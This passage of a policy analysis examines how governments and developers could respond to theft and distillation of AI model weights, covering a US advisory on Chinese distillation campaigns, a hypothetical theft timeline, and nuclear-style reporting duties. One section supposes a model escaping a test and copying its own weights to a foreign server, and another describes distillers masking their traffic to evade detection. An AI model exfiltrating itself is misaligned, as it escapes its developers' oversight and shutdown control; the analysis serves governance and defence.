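The Act does not include foreign governments among the recipients with whom it authorises companies to share. It does not forbid a developer to send the Dutch address straight to the Dutch agency, but a developer that did so could not count on the Act's protection. Sending the address through CISA would be safer.

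Second, the Act does not treat conduct as a cybersecurity threat if it only breaches consumer terms of service. This could exclude some distillation, particularly through ordinary subscriptions. A company that shared a list of suspected distillers might therefore have less protection than one that shared a thief's address. Evidence of false identities or stolen accounts would strengthen the company's position, because the conduct would then go beyond a breach of terms.

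The Act is also temporary. It lapsed on 1 October 2025. Congress revived it that November, then extended it early in 2026, but only until 30 September 2026. A developer should check whether a later extension is in force before relying on the Act.

### From the April memorandum to the September advisory

The US government's warnings about distillation show that the choice of audience matters. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum accusing China of industrial-scale distillation campaigns. Security Management reported that he promised to share information with American AI companies about foreign attempts at large-scale distillation and to help them coordinate their defences. The White House did not answer the magazine's request for details.

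The promise left out foreign companies, even those in allied countries. According to TechRadar, a State Department cable instead asked American diplomats around the world to raise the issue with their foreign counterparts. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the White House plan would frighten China's AI laboratories.

On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a warning they labelled TLP:CLEAR so that anyone could read it. Two days later WaterISAC, the information centre for water utilities, passed it on to its members. Its analyst acknowledged that the subject was outside the sector's usual concerns, but suggested that utilities ask their AI suppliers how they detect abused accounts.

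The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed the American models each had allegedly copied, including 12 for DeepSeek and 18 for Moonshot. They said the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. The companies allegedly hid their location by sending requests through unofficial resellers known as "transfer stations", using software that automatically switched to another path when a provider blocked one.

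Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes the warning signs the agencies recommended looking for, including accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately. Providers can respond by varying their answers or moving a suspected distiller to a weaker model without telling it.

### What the agencies held back

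The agencies did not explain how they knew which company had copied which model, and their passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot give no source for the lists. One footnote cites DeepSeek's technical report, but only for a training cost that the agencies call misleading. The agencies also give a single rough total of billions of tokens over millions of requests for all six companies. Anthropic's earlier account of three companies, which Toner cited to the senators, gave more precise numbers of accounts and exchanges.

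Readers can check some of the details against public release dates, and part of the DeepSeek list does not match. The agencies claim that DeepSeek copied the 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in late September. R1 had been available since January. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, or they may have given the wrong period.

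The Moonshot list also has problems. It includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a licence that lets others build on the model. It also seems to count one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana.

These mistakes do not show that the accusation is false, since Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations. But the mistakes matter more in a redacted document than in a full one, because readers who cannot see the evidence will judge the agencies' care by the few details they can verify.

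No foreign agency signed the September advisory, although it called for information sharing with "allied nations". A month later, American agencies and agencies from Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and Spain jointly published a warning, *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026). The warning included downloadable files of technical indicators, which security software can search for automatically. The warning signs that Help Net Security describes from the September advisory are patterns of behaviour, which each provider must interpret for itself.

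American agencies published the September accusations alone, but this does not show that their allies disbelieved them. The agencies sometimes publish alone even about ordinary hacking, as the FBI, NSA and CNMF did in August 2026 when they warned about another China-linked group. All the models listed as copied in the September accusations were American, so allied agencies may have had no evidence of their own. They may also have hesitated to call the copying malicious because it might be only a breach of contract under their own law.

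### How China answered

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), it called the accusation baseless and legally unfounded. It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and claimed that American developers extensively distil Chinese models. The ministry also objected that security agencies were protecting the interests of private companies. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, but remained willing to hold talks on AI.

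China's Foreign Ministry also rejected the accusations, although its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, admitted that she had not read the specific reports (Global Times published her remarks). AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions.

In its reply, the Commerce Ministry mostly addressed whether distillation is wrong and said very little about whether the six companies had done it. Better evidence would not settle whether distillation is wrong, but it might have influenced other governments, which had to decide whether to believe the American account before judging the practice.

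A notice about stolen weights would probably get a different response. No government openly defends breaking into a company's computers, so a country accused of harbouring the thief would be more likely to deny the facts. The quality of the evidence would then matter more than it did in September.

### Can foreign readers trust what they cannot check?

The main criticism of redacted notices is that foreign readers are expected to act on claims they cannot test. An official in Brazil who read the September advisory could not tell whether the agencies had intercepted messages inside the Chinese companies, studied American developers' logs or inferred the whole campaign from traffic patterns. If he restricted a Chinese model based on the advisory, he would struggle to defend the decision in court.

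Protecting sources justifies withholding some evidence, but not all of it. If the agencies had intercepted a message inside Moonshot, quoting it could help the company find the leak, and the agencies might then miss the next campaign. Totals from the developers' logs are much less sensitive. Separate figures for each company's accounts and requests would have made the advisory more convincing without naming a customer or exposing a source.

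Publishing the warning signs can also help distillers avoid detection. The agencies note that distillers already test whether providers are tampering with their answers. A distiller who reads that round-the-clock use looks suspicious can program his accounts to pause at night. The exact thresholds at which a provider raises an alarm therefore belong in an AMBER notice to other providers.

Foreign providers can test part of the claim by looking for the same patterns in their own logs. A match would suggest that someone was distilling their models, but not that the distiller was Chinese. It could also come from an honest customer whose automated agents use a model all night. If the provider followed the advice to secretly give suspects worse answers, that customer would get poorer service and never learn why. A provider should therefore have more than one warning sign before giving a customer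 worse answers, and should give customers a way to complain.

When the evidence has to stay secret, a foreign agency can examine it in confidence and co-sign the public version of the notice. The co-signature gives readers in that country their own agency's judgement. It is weaker than evidence, because an ally may sign out of loyalty or after seeing only a summary. The notice could reduce that doubt by stating whether each partner reviewed the underlying material or only endorsed the advice.

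The developer in the example can make its notice easier to check than the September advisory by stating how it knows each fact without revealing the source. For instance, it could write that the transfer time comes from its own network records, that the Dutch host confirmed the file's arrival, and that it only suspects who the buyer is. A foreign reader would then know which claims to rely on at once and which to investigate first.

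## One weight theft followed through every route

A route can be lawful and well designed and still deliver too late. The calendar below runs the theft from the Californian developer through all the routes at once. It is set in 2027, under laws that governments had adopted by December 2026. These dates are assumptions:

- 3 March, 02:14: the intruder logs in and starts copying the weights to the Dutch server, which takes 22 hours.
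- 5 March: he sends a copy to the company in the country that does not cooperate.
- 10 March, 09:00: the developer discovers the theft and tells the FBI the same day.
- 1 April: a prosecutor in San Francisco sends the Netherlands a formal request for the disk.
- 7 June: the British interface opens.

In this example, the developer also sells the model in the EU and has signed the Code of Practice, and the Dutch server is still intact on 10 March.

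### 10 March: the first hours

By the evening, a few people at the developer know about the theft, along with the FBI, the Dutch hosting company and the Dutch police contact point. The developer holds the access logs, the network records and the hashes of its weight files, while the host holds the stolen copy. The developer may secure its own machines and close the contractor's account. The American contact point may ask the Dutch one to have the server's data preserved, but no American official may search the disk yet.

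The thief can make more copies while the server is online, but disconnecting it would alert him that someone has noticed. It seems best for the host to copy the memory and disk before disconnecting the server, since another hour or two adds little to the time the thief has already had.

The transfer to the Dutch server ended almost 153 hours before the discovery. At 1 gigabit per second, the thief could have sent out 68 more copies in that time, one after another, and each recipient could have made more. He may have made only one copy, because a buyer will pay more for a model that no competitor has, but the developer cannot verify how many exist.

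The best chance to stop the theft was during the 22 hours of copying. If an alarm had gone off halfway through, the developer could have cut the connection without asking anyone abroad. The thief would have been left with half the file, which is probably useless without expensive retraining.

### 15 March: day 5

The AI Office receives the developer's first report. The Dutch cyber agency and the closed group of AI developers already have their redacted notices. If CISA's reporting rule is in force, CISA should have heard about the theft by 13 March. No British authority knows unless the developer chose to tell one.

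The AI Office may question the developer, but only the Dutch police can seize a server, and they may not need to wait for the American request. Since 2019, Dutch law has made it a crime to hold non-public data that one knows, or should suspect, came from a crime. The police could open their own case on that basis, and whether they do affects the rest of the timeline more than any treaty does.

Meanwhile, the company that received the weights could have removed the model's safety constraints. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says this takes little money or effort with published weights, although a model with a trillion parameters needs more hardware than most people have.

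### 25 March: day 15

California's 15-day reporting period would end now, but the developer owes the state no report because the theft has not injured anyone.

If the Dutch police opened a case, they have an image of the disk and can check it against the developer's hashes within hours. They may tell the FBI about a match without being asked, and the FBI would then know what the encrypted transfer contained. An American court would still want the disk image and its chain-of-custody record. If the Dutch police are waiting for a request, nobody has examined the data, because the prosecutor in San Francisco is still drafting the request.

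By now the thief could have altered his copies so that the hashes no longer match. Any hash lists the developer gave to cloud hosts are therefore most useful in the first days.

### 10 June: month 3

The British interface has been open for three days. Suppose a customer told the developer about it, and the developer tried ten of its 20 secret prompts. The model gave the planted answer to six of them, far more than chance would explain. The developer had told the AI Office on 1 June that it considered the incident resolved, so it should now file a new report.

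British police learn of the theft from the developer or the FBI. They may question the operator, seize his computers and obtain his payment records under British law. They cannot reach the machines running the model, which are in the non-cooperating country. Closing the website would cut off its customers only until the company found another reseller.

The American request has been in the Netherlands for ten weeks. The company abroad has had the model for 97 days, long enough to distil a new model with unrelated weights and delete the original.

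### 10 January 2028: month 10

If the request takes the old average of ten months, the prosecutor still doesn't have the disk image, which will reach San Francisco around 1 February. A Dutch investigation and a joint team could have delivered it months earlier. The disk and rental records can prove that the weights arrived in the Netherlands and perhaps who rented the server, but probably not what the company abroad knew.

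The stolen model has probably also lost much of its lead over open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that these trailed the best closed models by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If the gap is still similar, anyone may now be able to download a model that matches the stolen one at some tasks. The authorities would then gain less by recovering the copy.

### The routes compared

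| Route | Speed | Secrecy | Usable proof | Reach into the uncooperative state | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | About ten months on the old average | Good until the defence sees the evidence | Strong: disk images and records with a chain of custody | None without that state's consent | Searches and seizures; courts can punish the thief |
| Preservation request or police tip | Hours or days | Good, though the host learns of the inquiry | Little by itself, but it keeps or locates proof | None if the state is outside the Budapest Convention | Can freeze data |
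| Report to the AI Office and exchange between regulators | Five days to the AI Office; no known arrangement for passing it to Britain | Protected by law, but each new reader adds risk | Weak: a description of the evidence | None | Can question and fine the developer, not the thief |
| Redacted notice | Hours or days | Depends on the label | Weak: leads that recipients must check | People there can read a public notice, but need not act on it | None; recipients may block addresses and search their logs |

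No route gives the investigators power inside the uncooperative country. They have to work with what the thief and the company left elsewhere, such as the Dutch server, bank payments and the British reseller.

### Which aims each route can still serve

Only the preservation request is fast enough to help stop further copies, and only if the host also disconnects the server. Later efforts will probably fail if the thief has shared the file widely, but they may still be worthwhile if he kept it for a single buyer.

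**Warning possible targets.** Redacted notices are the best way to warn possible targets, and they do so within a day or two. But the notice to other developers leaves out the contractor's name, and the contractor's other clients may be the most exposed. The developer should therefore ask the contractor to warn those clients directly.

**Preparing for misuse** can take months and still be useful, because the stolen copy does not expire. Authorities need to know what the model can do, which they can learn from the developer's own tests. If it is good at finding software flaws, for example, the developer could let defenders use the original to find and repair the same flaws first. An exchange between regulators would help most with this aim, because other countries could learn from it what to prepare for.

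**Attributing the theft.** Sanctions and public accusations need less proof than a conviction, and governments can base them on secret intelligence. The Dutch rental records would still make an accusation more convincing abroad.

Legal assistance is slow, but prosecutors seeking to punish the thief can usually wait. In the United States, they generally have five years to bring federal charges, so a disk that arrives after ten months is still in time. A defendant facing prison may also agree to tell investigators who bought the other copies.

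### If an insider is caught at the airport

Suppose instead that an engineer with permission to open the weight files copies them to a portable drive, and the FBI arrests him at San Francisco airport. The drive, the access logs and the suspect are all in California, so prosecutors can prove the theft without foreign help.

If an engineer steals weights they were allowed to access, US prosecutors would more likely charge them with trade-secret theft, which also covers attempts, than with hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not violate the federal hacking law merely by misusing information they are allowed to access.

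The EU Code has a similar difficulty, because it refers to access or transfer by an "unauthorised actor". The engineer was authorised to open the files but not to take them away. The definition probably covers him, since it mentions transfer separately from access. But a developer that had recovered the drive might argue that the breach was not serious enough to report.

Recovering the drive does not prove that no other copies exist. The engineer may have uploaded the weights earlier or sent part of them to a buyer, and evidence of this may be in a foreign email account. A request for that evidence could fail the dual-criminality test, and without the evidence an espionage charge could fail, as Ding's did.

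An arrest can quickly become public and lead a foreign buyer to delete his messages. If the FBI knows about the buyer, it should send preservation requests before the arrest, unless waiting would let the engineer escape.

### If the model copies itself

Now suppose a model escapes from a test and copies its own weights to the Dutch server without anyone telling it to. There is no known case of this.

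This variant has no human suspect, and legal assistance depends on one. The Budapest Convention's offences require someone to act intentionally, and its rule on companies that supervise their staff poorly also requires that a person committed a crime. On the first day, police could still ask for the data to be preserved, because they could not yet rule out a human thief. If they later concluded that nobody had intended the copying, they would have weaker grounds for obtaining the disk.

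They might instead investigate whether the developer's own staff had committed an offence by running the test recklessly. The developer would then be a possible suspect as well as the victim, and its lawyers would probably advise it to volunteer as little information as possible.

Privacy law also applies differently if no human rented the server. Some of the rental records may not be personal data, so the host could share them more easily. But the model would have needed a way to pay, and if it used a stolen card or account, the records would contain another victim's personal data.

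The reporting duties fit this case better, since the EU Code expressly covers it and the American state laws may do so too.

A running copy of the stolen model could do harm while officials were still discussing the law. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, by Buie-Moltz, describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. A developer's shutdown control would probably not work on a copy running on someone else's server, so the Dutch host would have to switch that server off.

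Timothy Laseter, a business professor whom Buie-Moltz interviewed, fears that companies will hide problems if reporting them automatically leads to punishment or a shutdown. That risk may be greatest when there is no thief to blame. His colleague Chris Parker suggests learning from product recalls, where companies have reasons to disclose defects but face consequences if they fail to act. Parker's approach seems better than complete immunity, which would give a company less reason to repair its controls.

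### Would a dedicated channel help?

The calendar offers a practical test for new channels: whether they would give someone useful information earlier.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes that weight exfiltration should trigger international coordination even before it causes harm. The proposal follows the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report diseases such as smallpox regardless of the number of cases. The paper considers early escalation justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm.

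Weight theft clearly meets the conditions about time and visibility, since the developer sees the copying but not what the thief does next. The likelihood of severe harm depends on the model and the thief. A company that wants a cheaper chatbot is less dangerous than a group planning an attack, but the developer may not know which one has the weights. It therefore makes sense to report every theft of a highly capable model and assess the danger afterwards.

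Gomez and colleagues tested their scheme on ten incidents and variations of them. It classified five as needing international coordination and two as needing an alert, and discarded three. None of the ten was a weight theft, so the test provides little evidence of how well this trigger would work.

**Standing confidentiality agreements** would save the most time. If the AI Office and a British authority had one under Article 78(5), Britain could learn of the theft on 16 March instead of in June. It could use the extra 12 weeks to prepare a provenance test and watch for services running the stolen model. Governments need to sign such agreements before a theft, because negotiating one could take longer than this entire timeline.

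A 24/7 contact list for AI incidents would be cheap, but it would save hours rather than weeks. No one seems to have published a proposal for one, although the WHO's rules already require each country to have a health contact who can be reached at all times. Police already have contact points under the Budapest Convention, so a new list would mainly help regulators and AI security institutes, and only if the person who answered had permission to share information.

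*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that compares countries, credits them for belonging to networks of emergency response teams and joining international exercises with AI scenarios. These are useful signs of preparation, but they do not show whether an official could send a confidential report abroad at night. An exercise based on a weight theft could test that.

China might support such a list. A 2025 action plan from its Foreign Ministry endorsed global mechanisms for sharing threat information and responding to emergencies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) notes that it is uncertain how China would put this into practice.

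**A common incident format** would let authorities read and compare each other's reports more easily. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a format for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It narrows 88 possible criteria from four existing sources to 29, seven of them mandatory.

The OECD format fits weight theft poorly. It defines an incident as harm that results from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system. Copying a model's weights involves none of these, so the theft alone is at most a "hazard", something that could plausibly lead to harm. The format draws on a classification of AI systems, two collections of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls, but not on any standard for investigating computer intrusions. It also leaves privacy, intellectual-property and security laws unchanged, so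 it doesn't determine whether a report may be sent abroad.

Gekker and colleagues suggest extending existing cybersecurity standards to cover attacks on model weights. This seems more useful than the OECD format for the technical evidence, because many cyber agencies already use those standards. The OECD format could still provide the summary for regulators.

Gekker and colleagues also argue that one organisation dedicated to AI security could achieve far more than separate projects. Banerjee and Aarne would include data-centre operators in their proposed American centre. That is sensible, but the crucial operator in this example is Dutch, so the centre would also need foreign members or a partner in the Netherlands.

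### The nuclear duty to warn other states

States already have a duty to warn each other about stolen nuclear material. Under the *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2005), each member names a contact point. After a theft or a credible threat of one, a member must take appropriate steps to inform, "as soon as possible", the states that appear to it to be concerned. Where appropriate, it also informs the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

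If a state asks for help in recovering the material, the other members must help as much as is feasible under their own laws. They must also ensure that recovered material is returned. A state that receives information in confidence needs the sender's consent to pass it on. No member has to disclose information if its own law protects it or if disclosure would endanger its security.

Under a treaty on model weights similar to the nuclear convention, the United States would have to warn the Netherlands soon after 10 March, because the stolen file went there. It might not warn Britain until June, since the informing state decides which other states appear to be concerned. The nuclear convention also excludes material used for military purposes. A similar exclusion for AI could leave large gaps, because armed forces use some of the same models as civilians.

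The IAEA's incident register is separate from this duty. *Missing or Stolen*, by Gredinger and Kancsar, reports that 145 countries take part and share information voluntarily through national contact points. Only those countries and certain international organisations, such as Interpol, can see the detailed data. An IAEA official quoted in the article encourages all countries to report systematically, which suggests that some do not.

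The register contains 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Nuclear Engineering International reports that about 400 of the thefts occurred during transport, and that the material has not been recovered in more than 59% of those cases. That is roughly 240 cases, so even stolen physical objects often stay missing.

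Weight theft differs from the theft of nuclear material because copying leaves the original in place. A nuclear plant can discover missing uranium by measuring its stock, but a developer whose weights have been copied will still have every file and has to discover the copying from its logs. Border guards can detect some radioactive material, but no similar detector can recognise encrypted weights sent across a border by cable.

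Recovering stolen weights also achieves much less than recovering stolen uranium, because the thief may have kept another copy. The IAEA register includes reports of material coming back under control, but people keeping a register of stolen weights could never safely mark a case as closed.

Almost every state would want a stolen radioactive source found, but some might prefer to keep a stolen copy of a leading AI model. The nuclear system also relies on states supervising the companies that hold the material. The US government has no comparable system for closed weights, so it would first need a law requiring developers to report thefts.

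A register could still help if authorities used it to check suspicious models. When the British interface appeared in June, the police could search the register for recent thefts and find out whom to ask for a provenance test. Entries should be confidential and list a contact and perhaps the file hashes, but not the secret prompts.

### What nine other reporting systems suggest

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, but excluded security incidents such as weight theft. In the peer-reviewed version of their study, they note that sharing details of security weaknesses carries risks, whereas sharing information about safety hazards is essential for learning. Their findings about confidentiality are still relevant to a channel for reporting weight theft.

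Researchers have found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable, because the fear of penalties discourages voluntary reports. American aviation separates the two aims. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs a voluntary reporting system and removes identifying details from the reports. With certain exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use them for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

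A similar system for railways, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of 800 companies. Wei and Heim think AI developers may also be reluctant to join, partly because they compete so strongly. Low participation could be especially damaging in cases of weight theft. Only a few companies have frontier models, so if even one stayed out, the others might never hear about an attacker who was about to target them.

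Fear of lawsuits also discourages reporting. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. Companies may also keep fewer records if they expect opponents to use them in court. A developer with too few records might be unable to prove that anyone had copied its weights, so legal protection for reports should be combined with a duty to keep access logs.

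More reporting systems can make information harder to combine. In the US, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of which overlap. A new channel for AI incidents should therefore accept a copy of the EU report instead of requiring another form.

The definition of a reportable breach also matters. Some American states did not require companies to report breaches of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report thefts even when the thief had taken the key. States that closed this loophole received 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. A duty to report stolen weights should cover encrypted files whenever the thief might have the key.
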